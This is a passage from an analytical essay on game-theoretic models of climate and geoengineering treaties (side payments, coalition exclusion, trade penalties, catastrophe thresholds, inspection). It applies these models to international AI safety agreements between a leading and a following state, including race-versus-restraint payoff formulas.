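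Research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is less reassuring about what happens when countries can push back. One proposed method, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, could be so cheap that the country wanting the most cooling would impose its preferred temperature on everyone. Economists call this free driving. In *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019) ask what would change if other countries could warm the planet back up. In their model, this power prevents free driving but doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Countries may cooperate on cooling, agree that nobody will intervene, or escalate against one another, depending on how far apart their preferred temperatures are. Ansink and Weikard cite the paper to support their view that the threat of counter-measures favours cooperation, but it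 only partly supports that view.

### Coalitions that shut others out

Existing members of an agreement may prefer to exclude a country whose entry would move the terms away from what they want. Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, study this in a game where countries choose how much to cool the planet by geoengineering. They assume that no small country could keep up geoengineering that harmed much of the world, because the major powers among its victims would intervene, but that a sufficiently powerful coalition might. They use climate simulations to estimate how different amounts of cooling would affect each region. The coalitions that form are as small as possible while still powerful enough to act. Each additional member would force a compromise on the temperature, so members gain by excluding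 countries with other preferences.

This reverses the usual difficulty with emissions treaties, since outsiders want to get in and the members refuse them.

*SRM on the table* (Pezzoli, Emmerling and Tavoni, 2023) adds emissions cuts to the game. (SRM stands for solar radiation management, another name for solar geoengineering.) The model divides the world into 17 regions and lets a coalition use geoengineering only if it has at least half of the world's economic output. Of the possible coalitions, 1,853 meet this threshold but would fall below it if any member left. The researchers tested these coalitions and found none that would benefit from adding members.

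They then checked how many coalitions hold together if a single departure ends all cooperation. Only one does without geoengineering, compared with between 493 and 666 with it, depending on how harmful its side effects are. If the other members keep cooperating after a departure, no coalition holds together without geoengineering, and between 91 and 229 do with it. Members lose the benefit of geoengineering if they leave, because the coalition needs all of them to reach the threshold. But most of the cooling in these coalitions comes from geoengineering, and cooperation on emissions adds only about half a degree.

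Canada behaves much like the expected winner in the three-state example. It is already cold, and it typically rejects coalitions with hot countries that want a lot of cooling. The coalitions that do include it use considerably less geoengineering. Pezzoli and colleagues suggest that, if countries could look further ahead, Canada might stay in a coalition it disliked so that hotter countries would not form one without it.

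Exclusion works in these models because outsiders can't act alone. Finus and Furini (2022) question this assumption in Ricke and colleagues' work, since the model includes no reason why a non-member couldn't deploy geoengineering by itself. For AI, the objection applies mainly to states with frontier developers. The signatories of a safety agreement could exclude a state without advanced AI to keep it from diluting the text, and they would lose little by its absence. If they exclude a state that can train frontier models, they may get a stricter text, but that state can go on building the systems that worry them.

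## What the models say about side payments and linkage

Side payments among a treaty's members work only if the treaty produces enough gains for all of them. Issue linkage adds something from outside the treaty, either a benefit only members get or a penalty only non-members suffer. In some models of climate treaties, one or the other is enough to expand a treaty from two or three countries to every country.

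### When the gains cover the payments

Side payments can keep every member in a treaty if the members' combined payoff is larger than the sum of what each would get by leaving while the others stayed in. The members that gain from the treaty can then compensate those that lose. If the combined payoff is smaller than that sum, no payments among the members will hold the treaty together. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008) prove this in the working paper *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, later published in a journal as Fuentes-Albero and Rubio (2010). They call a treaty that meets the condition "potentially" self-enforcing, because its members may still fail to agree on how to divide the surplus.

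Side payments can't help when countries are identical. In the earlier example with ten identical countries, a treaty of four gives its members 56 in total, or 14 each. Each would get 15.5 by leaving, so keeping all four would take 62, and no member has a surplus to pay the others.

Now suppose one of the ten countries gains 20 from each unit of restraint and the other nine gain 1 each, while all ten have the same costs (c = 1). A treaty among all ten raises total restraint from 29 to 290.

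| | Payoff in the treaty | Payoff if it leaves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keen country | 5,379.5 | 1,820 | +3,559.5 |
| Each of the other nine | −130.5 | 252.5 | −383 |

The nine other countries need 383 each, or 3,447 in total. The keen country can pay that and still be 112.5 better off than if it left. Without payments, no treaty would be stable. The other countries would leave any treaty that included the keen country, and the keen country would want to join any treaty among the others.

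The payments have to match what each member would get by leaving. One rule does this by first giving each member its payoff from leaving and then a share of whatever remains. Colmer (2011), in *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, compares this rule with older ones such as the Shapley value, which pays members according to how much they contribute to the coalition. The older rules can send money in the wrong direction and break up a coalition that had enough gains to survive.

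### Which differences between countries help

In *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001), Barrett studied two types of country, each choosing only whether to pollute or abate. As Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge describe his argument, a strong difference between the types effectively commits some countries to staying out of any treaty that doesn't include payments. The countries that care more can then buy the others' participation, which raises cooperation far above the level reached without payments.

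Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge let countries choose any level of emissions and found that the effect of side payments depends on how the countries differ. Payments achieve little if countries differ only in how expensive it is to cut emissions, because as the treaty grows, the low-cost countries' gain from leaving rises faster than the high-cost countries' ability to pay them to stay. If countries differ only in how much pollution harms them, payments can hold together a larger treaty when the differences in harm are larger.

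Finus and McGinty (2019) went further in *The anti-paradox of cooperation* by letting benefits and costs differ for every country. They found that, with side payments, a treaty of all countries is stable under many patterns of benefits and costs, sometimes with very large gains. The title is a reply to the "paradox of cooperation" mentioned earlier.

Their working paper, Finus and McGinty (2015), gives a condition for countries with equal costs. A treaty of ten holds if the squares of the members' shares of the total benefit add up to at least 0.47. In the example above the sum is 0.49, because the keen country has 69% of the benefit. As the number of members grows, the threshold rises towards 0.5, which one country with about 71% of the benefit would meet by itself. For some distributions of the benefit, such as when one country has 65% and another has 30%, payments can keep everyone in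 the treaty however the costs are distributed.

The gains are largest when the countries that benefit most from restraint are also those for which it is most expensive, because they can pay for restraint in countries where it is cheaper. Finus and McGinty think that climate change fits this pattern, with rich countries as the payers. Without payments, the same pattern limits a stable treaty to fewer than three members. Li (2021) proves in *A comment on 'the anti-paradox of cooperation'* that if the pattern holds across all countries, the members of a stable coalition always have high benefits and high costs, so the countries where restraint is cheapest stay outside it.

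A treaty of all countries can also be stable without payments if the countries that benefit most from restraint have the lowest costs of restraint. In Finus and McGinty's example, two of ten countries together get 84% of the benefit and have very low costs, while the other eight get 2% each and have costs more than a thousand times as high. Full cooperation produces 2.4 times as much restraint as no treaty. However, the formula implies that a treaty between the two big countries alone would capture about 91% of the possible gain in welfare. The other eight add little, as the small countries did in the earlier example of ten unequal countries.

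### Sharing the bill

The example with one keen country leaves out the problem that payers can free ride on one another. If two countries are keen, each may prefer to leave and let the other finance the treaty. With ten countries and equal costs, a single payer has to gain about 19 times as much from restraint as each of the others to finance the treaty. Two equally keen payers would each have to gain about 130 times as much as each of the other eight. With three, no difference is large enough. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge likewise found that only one or two countries can buy cooperation in their model. These results are discouraging for an AI agreement whose benefits would be spread over a hundred worried states, none of which would gain enough to finance it alone.

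Recipients also have reason to exaggerate. Colmer notes that under the better sharing rule, a country with a higher payoff from leaving receives more in total. Suppose the keen country in the example pays the nine others the minimum, leaving each with 252.5. If one of them convincingly claims to gain nothing from restraint, its payment rises from 383 to 392, and the treaty requires slightly less restraint from everyone. Together, these changes raise its true payoff to 280.

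If all nine make this claim, total restraint falls from 290 to 200, and each gets only 200. Yet a country that told the truth while the other eight exaggerated would get even less, 180.5. The usual models rule out such exaggeration by assuming that countries know one another's payoffs, an assumption that is especially doubtful for AI.

Hoel and Schneider (1997) found that the prospect of payment can also backfire, because it gives a country less reason to join for nothing. In their model, the largest stable treaty is smaller with payments than without, unless all countries would have joined anyway. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge argue that this result depends on how the model treats social pressure, which it represents as a cost that varies with the number of signatories.

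Finally, Kapstein (2025) argues in *Side Payments in World Politics* that side payments work only if the recipient believes the money will arrive, which is difficult when nobody can enforce a promise between states. According to Princeton SPIA's *When do side payments between countries generate positive results*, he found that both sides are more likely to keep to a deal when the payment imposes little political or economic burden. Climate payments might not be small, since *Side payments*, which simulates the growth of climate clubs, puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A paying government could reduce its own risk by paying in instalments, one after each year of compliance, but the recipient would then have to trust it to keep paying.

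### Payments among twelve regions

Models fitted to real economies give less promising results than the best theoretical cases. Finus reports results from the Stability of Coalitions model (STACO), which divides the world into twelve regions and estimates the costs and benefits of cutting emissions from 2010 to 2110. Without payments, no coalition is stable. China, for example, would have to make large cuts because it can make them cheaply, but it would gain little from them.

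The table shows what happens under six rules for sharing a coalition's gains. Emissions cuts are averages compared with business as usual.

| Who gets the larger shares | Stable coalition | Emissions cut | World welfare ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | None | 4.6% | 1,960 |
| High emitters | United States, China, Eastern Europe, energy exporters | 8.6% | 3,418 |
| Large economies | European Union, China | 7.3% | 2,942 |
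| Equal shares | China, India, Eastern Europe | 5.9% | 2,499 |
| Poorer regions | China, India | 5.5% | 2,334 |
| Populous regions | China, energy exporters | 5.2% | 2,190 |
| Low emitters | Brazil with China or Eastern Europe | 4.6–4.8% | 1,981–2,059 |
| Full cooperation | Not stable | 21.4% | 6,031 |

The best rule achieves about 36% of the possible gain in welfare, but it is hard to defend as fair because it gives the most to the regions that pollute the most. Rules that favour poorer regions or low emitters do much worse because they leave too little for the rich regions whose membership would matter. An AI agreement might face a similar choice between fairness and effectiveness if the states best placed to race demanded the largest share of the benefits.

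These rules divide the gains relative to having no treaty, so a member may still do better by leaving while the others continue. Payments based on what each region would get by leaving might therefore achieve more. But models other than STACO have also produced disappointing results. Botteon and Carraro (1997), in *Environmental Coalitions with Heterogeneous Countries*, modelled five regions under two sharing rules and never found a stable coalition of more than three.

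In STACO, a few small coalitions are also stable without any payments if every existing member has to approve newcomers. If regions can also form several separate agreements, the best result is worth $2,452 billion, roughly the same as a single treaty with equal shares. For instance, China joins the energy exporters while Russia and its neighbours join a different group.

### Benefits for members only

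A treaty can attract members without paying them by offering something that outsiders can't have. In a 1997 paper on research cooperation, Carraro and Siniscalco modeled an environmental treaty linked to joint research. A country that leaves the treaty still gets cleaner air from the others' emissions cuts, but it loses access to the research results, which members can keep to themselves.

The benefit has to be larger the more countries the treaty includes. In the example with ten identical countries, access to the research would have to be worth 1.5 to each member to hold a treaty of four together, 17.5 for a treaty of eight and 31.5 for all ten. Full cooperation on emissions makes each country 40.5 better off than no treaty, so for a treaty of all ten, the research would have to be worth more than three quarters as much as the climate cooperation it is meant to support.

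Members must also be willing to shut out a country that leaves. If that country has some of the best laboratories, the other members lose its contribution to the research. This would be true of a leader in AI, which would have the most to contribute to a shared programme and the least to learn from the others.

Linkage can also damage the research cooperation. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* examines whether countries would vote to link two issues before negotiations begin. Linking them may bring more countries into the agreement on the public good but reduce the number that cooperate on the other issue. A country willing to join a research programme may turn down a package that also requires it to cut emissions.

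### Penalties for outsiders

A treaty can also penalize countries that stay out. In *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997), Barrett showed that a credible threat to restrict trade with outsiders may sustain full cooperation. If the threat works, every country joins and the members never have to carry it out.

For example, suppose trade between any two of the ten identical countries is worth 4 to each of them, and signatories refuse to trade with outsiders. A country that left a treaty of all ten would lose its trade with the other nine, worth 36. It would end up with 45.5 instead of 81.5. It gets 50 as a member, so it stays.

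The same ban discourages countries from joining a small treaty, because a signatory gives up its trade with everyone outside. With these numbers, a country gains by joining only if more than six others have already joined. There are two stable outcomes: all ten countries join, or none do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game like this one, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

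A threat to ban trade is more credible than a threat to abandon the whole treaty. If one of the ten countries left, each of the remaining nine would lose trade worth 4 by enforcing the ban, but would lose 32 by giving up on emissions cuts. Even so, they would do better by continuing to trade with the country that left.

Nordhaus proposes a milder penalty, a tariff on non-members. His model in *Climate Clubs* (2015) has 15 regions, tariffs between zero and 10%, and target carbon prices between $12.50 and $100 per ton of carbon dioxide. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions made minimal emissions cuts. At the two lowest carbon prices, $12.50 and $25, fairly low tariffs brought in every region, but wide participation became harder to sustain as the price rose.

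Members have more reason to carry out this threat than to impose a ban, because a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it. Foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, and the government collects the tariff revenue. However, Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. That may be reasonable if the outsider is a small country facing a large club, but much less so if it is the United States or China.

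Penalties also affect an expected winner differently from a free rider, because a club that can force the winner to join gives it a much stronger reason to block the club beforehand. The winner in the earlier three-state example would sign only if staying out cost it at least 15.5, the same amount as the side payment it would otherwise need. A payment compensates the winner for its loss, but a penalty leaves it with a payoff of −27.5, compared with −6 if there were no treaty. It would therefore give up as much as 21.5 to stop the treaty from forming, compared with 6 if there were no penalty.

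### Minimum participation and the cost of leaving

Many treaties take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them. In the trade example, a threshold of eight solves the problem of going first, because a country that ratifies early loses no trade while it waits. Once eight have ratified, none of them wants to leave, and the other two gain by joining.

A ratification threshold can also work without any trade penalty. If all ten countries have to ratify, a single refusal ends the treaty, so each would sign. But the threat to end the treaty is weak for the same reason as the threat to abandon one after a single exit. The other nine would do better to go ahead without the country that refused, and a country that foresees this may hold out. A threshold that makes an expected winner's ratification essential is counterproductive, because the veto lets the winner demand more in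 return for signing, as in the three-state example.

Making it costly to leave can also stabilize a treaty. Grabisch and colleagues add an exit cost to a model in which countries join or leave one at a time. The cost might be money or damage to a country's reputation. Their example has three countries that are vulnerable to pollution and one that isn't. Without an exit cost, only treaties between two vulnerable countries are stable, and total emissions are 14.4. If leaving costs at least 1.424, a treaty among all four is stable and emissions fall to 11.25.

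The exit cost keeps members in, but it doesn't give anyone a new reason to join. If a vulnerable country joins first, a second one follows, and the treaty stops at two members as before. All four countries join only if the invulnerable country joins first, which has a 19% probability. The others then want to join because the treaty obliges the invulnerable country to cut its emissions for their benefit.

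It is hard to see why the invulnerable country would go first. It does so in the model because every country's payoff is, by convention, zero until the process begins, but in reality it would already be getting 4.5 on its own. Inside the treaty of four, its payoff before any payments is only 3.076, and the exit cost prevents it from leaving. Grabisch and colleagues propose dividing the combined payoff in a way that would bring the country back up to 4.5 on average. Without a reliable promise of that compensation, a country that expects to lose from a treaty has even more reason not to sign if an exit cost would keep it from leaving.

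## Where the comparison between climate and AI holds and where it fails

The climate models are based on assumptions about who benefits from restraint, how damage builds up, what countries can see and what a payment does. Several of these assumptions fit AI badly, but that doesn't always make agreement harder, and it can affect a free rider and an expected winner in opposite ways.

### Whether AI safety is a public good

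In the standard climate model, restraint contributes to a public good, which benefits every country whether or not it helped provide it, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Several international statements also describe AI safety as a public good, but Blomquist and colleagues show that the statements apply the term to different things. The 2024 Venice Statement, from a series of dialogues on AI safety, applies it to safety protocols and verification methods, while the Manhattan Declaration of the same year applies it to scientific understanding of AI.

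The argument for the comparison is that if an agreement makes a global catastrophe less likely, it protects every country, including those that refused to sign. Safety knowledge also has some features of a public good, since a method for testing models doesn't wear out with use, and researchers in the field have usually published openly.

Much of what produces safety, however, is private. Computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and companies can keep their methods secret. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Better tools for understanding how a model works, for example, may improve oversight but also help a rival build a stronger system. Blomquist and colleagues add the political objection that calling safety everyone's responsibility may take pressure off the few states and companies that create most of the risk.

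The two sides are partly talking about different things. A low risk of global catastrophe is a public good in the economist's sense, but many of the tools for achieving it are not. Models of climate agreements therefore describe the aim of an AI agreement better than the means. Even the aim isn't good for every state by that state's own standards, because a state that expects to gain from advanced AI can't escape the effects of other states' restraint.

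### Restraint changes who is ahead

In Barrett's formula, a unit of restraint by any country is worth b to every country. In AI, restraint also changes the distance between rivals. If the leader slows down, both countries get a safer world, but the follower also gains ground on the leader.

Scholars of international relations have long argued about how often such concerns prevent cooperation. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, set out the pessimistic view that a state will turn down even a large gain if it expects its partners to gain more. He wrote a state's payoff as

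V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap. Suppose a joint cap is worth 10 to the leader and 25 to the follower. The leader values the cap at 10 − 15k, so it refuses if k is above about 0.67.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, objected that Grieco had neglected what happens if a deal fails. A state may hate that an ally gains far more from an alliance but still join because the alliance saves it from destruction. A state that leads in AI and thinks a race could end in disaster might accept a smaller lead for the same reason.

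Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more. For example, suppose the leader gains 10 and compares itself with the average of nine other states. If one of them gains 25 and the other eight gain 10 each, the average gap is only about 1.7, and the leader now refuses only if k is above 6.

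Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the argument, and Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*). The dispute matters a good deal for climate but less for frontier AI, which is a contest between two leading states, because even Snidal expects relative gains to hinder cooperation when there are only two.

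*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traced states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to a fixed preference for being ahead. On this view, k, the weight a state gives to relative gains, should be high only when a rival could use its advantage to coerce that state. The same government might therefore tolerate a rival's larger share of the chatbot market but refuse any deal that narrowed its own lead in military AI.

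### A handful of states instead of two hundred

The limit of three signatories matters less for AI because so few states have frontier developers. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. Two or three states might limit their most dangerous systems to protect themselves, which would also make the rest of the world safer.

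With so few states, however, no other state can replace one that refuses. Suppose two identical states have b and c equal to 1. Each gets 2 under a treaty and 1.5 without one. If either refuses, the treaty ends, so a state that hoped to free-ride on the other's participation loses 0.5. An expected winner prefers to have no treaty, so it gets the outcome it wants by refusing.

The number of important states may also grow. The research group AI Impacts (2016) warned that if superintelligence took decades to arrive, countries such as India and Brazil might by then rival the United States. An agreement between today's two leaders would need new members, each with its own demands, and the free-riding problem would return.

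### When one developer can cause the harm

Climate damage depends on total emissions, so an extra ton saved in one country makes up for a ton emitted in another, but a single careless developer might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe. Economists describe problems of this kind with the weakest-link model, in which whoever provides the least protection sets the level for everyone. The usual example is a dyke, because the sea comes in at the lowest point.

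Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, apply this rule to the two-stage treaty model. Total restraint Q becomes the smallest individual contribution instead of the sum of all contributions. If all countries are identical, they don't need a treaty, because free riding brings no advantage. Any country that did less than the others would lower its own protection along with theirs.

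If countries differ, the least interested one sets the level of effort, and the others match it because doing more would be wasted. Caparrós and Finus prove that no treaty can raise this level without side payments, because the least interested country would have to do more than it wants and would leave. With payments, at least one stable treaty always raises the level, and sometimes a treaty that includes every country is stable.

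A treaty is more likely to succeed with one very keen country than with several fairly keen ones. Suppose three countries have equal costs (c = 1) and gain 1, 1 and 7 from each unit of protection. A treaty of all three raises the level of protection from 1 to 3. The keen country is 10 better off than if it left, which is enough to cover the 4 that the other two need between them to take part. If the gains are instead 1, 4 and 4, the treaty again raises the level to 3, and the reluctant country needs 2. But each keen country is only 0.625 better off inside the treaty, because if it left, the other would keep the level at 2.5. Their combined gain of 1.25 is 0.75 too small to cover what the reluctant country needs, so the treaty fails.

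Caparrós and Finus assume that every country wants at least some protection. An expected winner from AI doesn't, but their method can still be used to work out its effect. In the earlier example, two worried states with b = 3 could supply 12 units of restraint without the winner, whose b was −1. Under the weakest-link rule, the winner supplies zero, so the overall level is zero whatever the other two do. The winner can therefore block restraint without lobbying or threatening anyone.

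The worried states can still buy some restraint. If one of them forms a treaty with the winner, the two choose a level of 1. The worried state must pay the winner 1.5, but is still 1 better off than with no treaty. The other worried state pays nothing, matches the level, and ends up 2.5 better off. A treaty of all three isn't stable even with payments. Each worried state therefore has reason to wait for the other to pay.

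Solar geoengineering has a similar structure, since a single state, which Weitzman calls the "free driver," sets the temperature for everyone. In AI, the state most willing to take risks could play this part, and the others couldn't cancel the danger by being more careful themselves.

Real AI risk probably lies between the two rules. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the overall risk is about 27%. If two of them cut their own risk to 1%, the overall risk falls to about 12%, even if the third changes nothing. Worried states would then have good reason to act without a state that expects to gain from AI, which weakens that state's veto.

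Blomquist and colleagues think different parts of AI safety depend on countries' efforts in different ways. Common standards for assessing models need contributions from many countries, while monitoring is only as good as it is in the weakest jurisdiction. A breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system behaves, has to happen only once. AI Impacts similarly separates the technical problem of controlling superintelligence, which one country might solve for everyone, from the problem of avoiding a race, which requires several countries to hold back. A country that expects to win the race may be willing to fund the research but refuse to hold back.

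### Catastrophe thresholds

In the standard model, every unit of restraint is worth the same. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, added a threshold for total restraint, below which every country suffers an extra loss, X.

Suppose the ten identical countries, again with b and c equal to 1, all know that they need 120 units of restraint to avoid a catastrophe that would lower each one's payoff by 100. If each supplies 12 units, each gets a payoff of 48. A country that cut its own restraint to 1 would save 71.5 in costs, but it would lose 11 in ordinary benefits and suffer the catastrophe, leaving it with 8.5. Each country therefore keeps to its 12 units without any threat of punishment.

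The countries could still fail. If all the others do almost nothing, no single country can reach 120, so it does almost nothing too. As with the trade ban, this is a coordination problem, and Barrett considers treaties well suited to getting everyone to expect success. Coordination works only if the loss, X, is large. If X were below 60.5, a country would do better by doing less and letting the catastrophe happen, even though the group would gain from avoiding it whenever X was above 2.

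Most of this no longer holds when the threshold's location is uncertain. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200 units, each unit of restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, which is worth 0.5 to each country. This has the same effect as raising b from 1 to 1.5, but the limit of three signatories doesn't depend on b. With no treaty, the chance of catastrophe is 92.5%. The best stable treaty lowers it to 88%, while full cooperation would lower it to 25%.

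In an experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that players' behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty about where the threshold for catastrophe lies. Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less in Barrett's model. If that carries over to AI, research that identifies the level of capability at which developers lose control could do more for an agreement than research on how bad the outcome would be. Nobody yet knows where such a threshold lies, or whether there is only one.

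Barrett assumes identical countries, so his model contains no expected winner. Suppose one of the ten is an expected winner, with b = −1 instead of 1, so that it loses from every unit supplied. If the other nine supply 12 units each, it will do the same, because it gets −192 if the threshold is met and −208 if it supplies nothing and the catastrophe follows. But it would get −109 if nobody tried to reach the threshold. It would therefore join a treaty that was sure to go ahead, but work beforehand to prevent it. It would want the treaty to succeed only if its loss from the catastrophe exceeded 183.

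Gradual damage also gives countries time to change their minds. The blogger act65 (2025) argues in *Why AGI is not like climate change* that overfishing and climate change become easier to address as the damage becomes visible and the gains from cheating shrink. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) But an AI lead may grow with use, and there may be only one round of competition. The argument probably understates how much governments could learn from smaller accidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that a few prominent incidents anywhere can cause enough unease to hold a technology back everywhere, which gives even competitors a reason to share some safety information. But a state that expects to win within a few years may not wait for such incidents.

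### Inspection can reveal too much

The climate models leave out secret cheating, which negotiators on AI have to consider. Inspections solve only part of the problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring an arms deal must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

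In their model, a state cheats if the expected gain from secret arming exceeds the expected loss from being caught. Suppose that secret arming costs 2 and has a 10% chance of success before anyone reacts, and that success is worth 100. The expected gain is 8. Suppose also that the deal gives the state a surplus of 20, and that outsiders have a 20% chance of detecting an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Cheating is then revealed, by success or detection, 28% of the time. The expected loss is 5.6, so the state cheats. If inspections raise the chance of detection to 50%, the expected loss rises to 11 and the state complies.

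But if success is worth 300, the expected gain from cheating is 28. This exceeds the whole surplus of 20, so even certain detection wouldn't deter it. A state that expects a decisive advantage from AI may be in this position, especially if it could succeed before others had time to respond.

States may also resist inspections that could help their enemies. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War, and Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a fear that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which governments could count through espionage.

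An inspector in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models or what the military uses them for. The leading state has the most to lose from this, so it may refuse inspection even if it would accept the limits. Because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, some checks could take place outside data centres, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that this also makes verification depend on international cooperation. War on the Rocks warns that the broader analogy with arms control may fail because some earlier agreements rested on parity and shared vulnerability, and a race that could end in a lasting monopoly may offer neither.

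### Payments that shift power

In the models with side payments, a payment moves value from one country to another and changes nothing else. Paying a country to close a coal plant comes close to this, but giving it access to advanced AI also makes it more powerful. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises this problem for a proposed "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would develop advanced AI and spread its benefits among countries. Its technology would have to be powerful enough to matter internationally, yet its members would have to avoid spreading dangerous systems.

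Money is safer, but a promise of future money may be worth little once power has shifted. Powell (2004) shows that large, rapid changes in relative power can lead to wasteful conflict even when a better bargain exists. Suppose a leader and a follower could share 100 a year for ten years, while racing would waste 20 a year and leave each with 40. The leader offers the follower 45 a year to stop competing. Both would gain if the leader kept its word, but after one year the leader would be strong enough to hold the follower to 10 a year. Even if the leader paid the follower all 100 in the first year, the follower could count on only 190 in total, so it races, which would bring it 400.

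If the change were slow, the leader could keep the follower in the deal. For example, if the follower's yearly payoff from starting a race fell by 3 each year, the leader could pay it 67 in the first year and less each year after that. The bargain fails because the change is too fast for any single payment to make up for everything the follower gives up at once.

Suppose worried states offer an expected winner yearly payments to give up its lead. Once the lead is gone, they have less reason to keep paying, and the winner may be unable to regain its lead. A winner that foresees this will want most of the compensation in advance, but the payers would then lose the protection that instalments give them.

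### Governments don't build the systems

The climate models treat each country as a single decision-maker that controls its own emissions. This assumption is inaccurate for both AI and climate, where companies and households burn most of the fuel. Governments use taxes and regulation to limit those emissions, and they could do the same for AI, with far fewer companies to regulate. However, Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules.

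The larger difficulty is that a company may expect to lose from an agreement that would benefit its country as a whole. A developer that expects to dominate the world market may press its government to refuse such a treaty. A side payment to the treasury wouldn't compensate the company, so it might keep lobbying even after the government had gained enough to sign.

Companies can also have reasons to want an agreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that a company can't credibly promise to maintain safety standards unless an outsider enforces them. A developer that would slow down if its rivals did could welcome a treaty that binds them all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also warns that a new administration may abandon what the last one negotiated, which matters for any bargain that relies on years of payments or inspections.

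### The effect on an expected winner

The table shows how the differences bear on a state that already expects to win.

| Assumption in the climate models | Frontier AI | Effect on an expected winner |
|---|---|---|
| Others' restraint helps every country | It also changes who is ahead | More likely to refuse |
| Many countries matter | Very few do | More likely to refuse, since one refusal can end the agreement |
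| Total effort decides the harm | One developer may be enough | More likely to refuse and to demand a high price |
| Damage grows smoothly | A catastrophe may have a threshold | Less likely to refuse if the threshold is known and the loss reaches the winner too |
| Everyone can see who complies | Inspection may expose secrets | More likely to refuse, especially if it leads |
| Payments change nothing else | They can shift power | More likely to refuse |
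| Governments control the activity | Companies do | Either, depending on what the companies want |

Most of the entries point towards refusal. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reaches a similarly pessimistic result by a different method, scoring several problems on how hard it is to coordinate on them. The governance of transformative AI scores as harder than climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. He also judges AI less favourable than successful arms control cases on most of eight dimensions. However, the index is a heuristic, and its scores are based on his own assessments.

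Dasdan's diagnosis that AI development is this kind of trap also holds only if each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do. The danger of losing control could break that condition because, as act65 concedes, racing increases the danger. This gives an expected winner a reason to sign that is missing from the climate models, where a country that gains from warming doesn't risk destroying itself by emitting more than its rivals.

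## Models of AI agreements between a leader and a follower

Several researchers have modelled AI agreements directly, with payoffs that include both the prize for winning a race and the danger of losing control. Nearly all of these models have two players, usually meant to be the United States and China. In three of them, one state is ahead of the other and both must decide whether to accept limits. The leader is harder to persuade in the first model, but the follower can be harder to persuade in the other two. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how an agreement would affect the leader's advantage.

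### When the favourite would sign

Aarne and Petrie include a short model in an appendix to their study of AI chips with built-in enforcement of agreed rules. Each state gets 1 from an agreement that keeps the two sides roughly equal. Winning a race is worth U(W). Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which a race causes with probability P(doom). A state whose chance of winning is p therefore expects

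U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × p

from racing, and it signs if this is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W), a compromise between what would suit a state that values every gain in territory and resources and one that mainly wants to keep what it has. For P(doom) they suggest at least 10%. In a 2023 survey, the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and Aarne and Petrie reason that a race without coordination would be riskier. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%, a state signs if its chance of winning is below 74%.

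A leader with an 80% chance of winning would refuse, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it. The claim that such a leader may still gain by joining therefore holds only with slightly different values. The leader signs if it estimates the risk at more than about 17%, or if it values winning at less than about 1.39. If it estimates the risk at more than a third, it signs even when it is certain to win.

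The table applies the formula to other values. It shows the highest chance of winning at which a state would still sign.

| Value of winning, U(W) | 10% risk | 20% risk | 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 93% | Any chance | Any chance |
| 1.5 | 74% | 83% | Any chance |
| 2 | 56% | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | 37% | 42% | 56% |

In the bottom row, two evenly matched states would both rather race unless they thought the risk was well above 20%.

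The follower is easy to persuade in this model. With a 20% chance of winning, it expects 0.27 from a race and gets 1 from the agreement. It could give the leader the 0.08 that the leader would lose by agreeing and still be far better off than in a race.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe probably makes racing look worse than it is, since most states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3, the leader's payoff from racing would rise from 1.08 to 1.13 and the follower's from 0.27 to 0.49.

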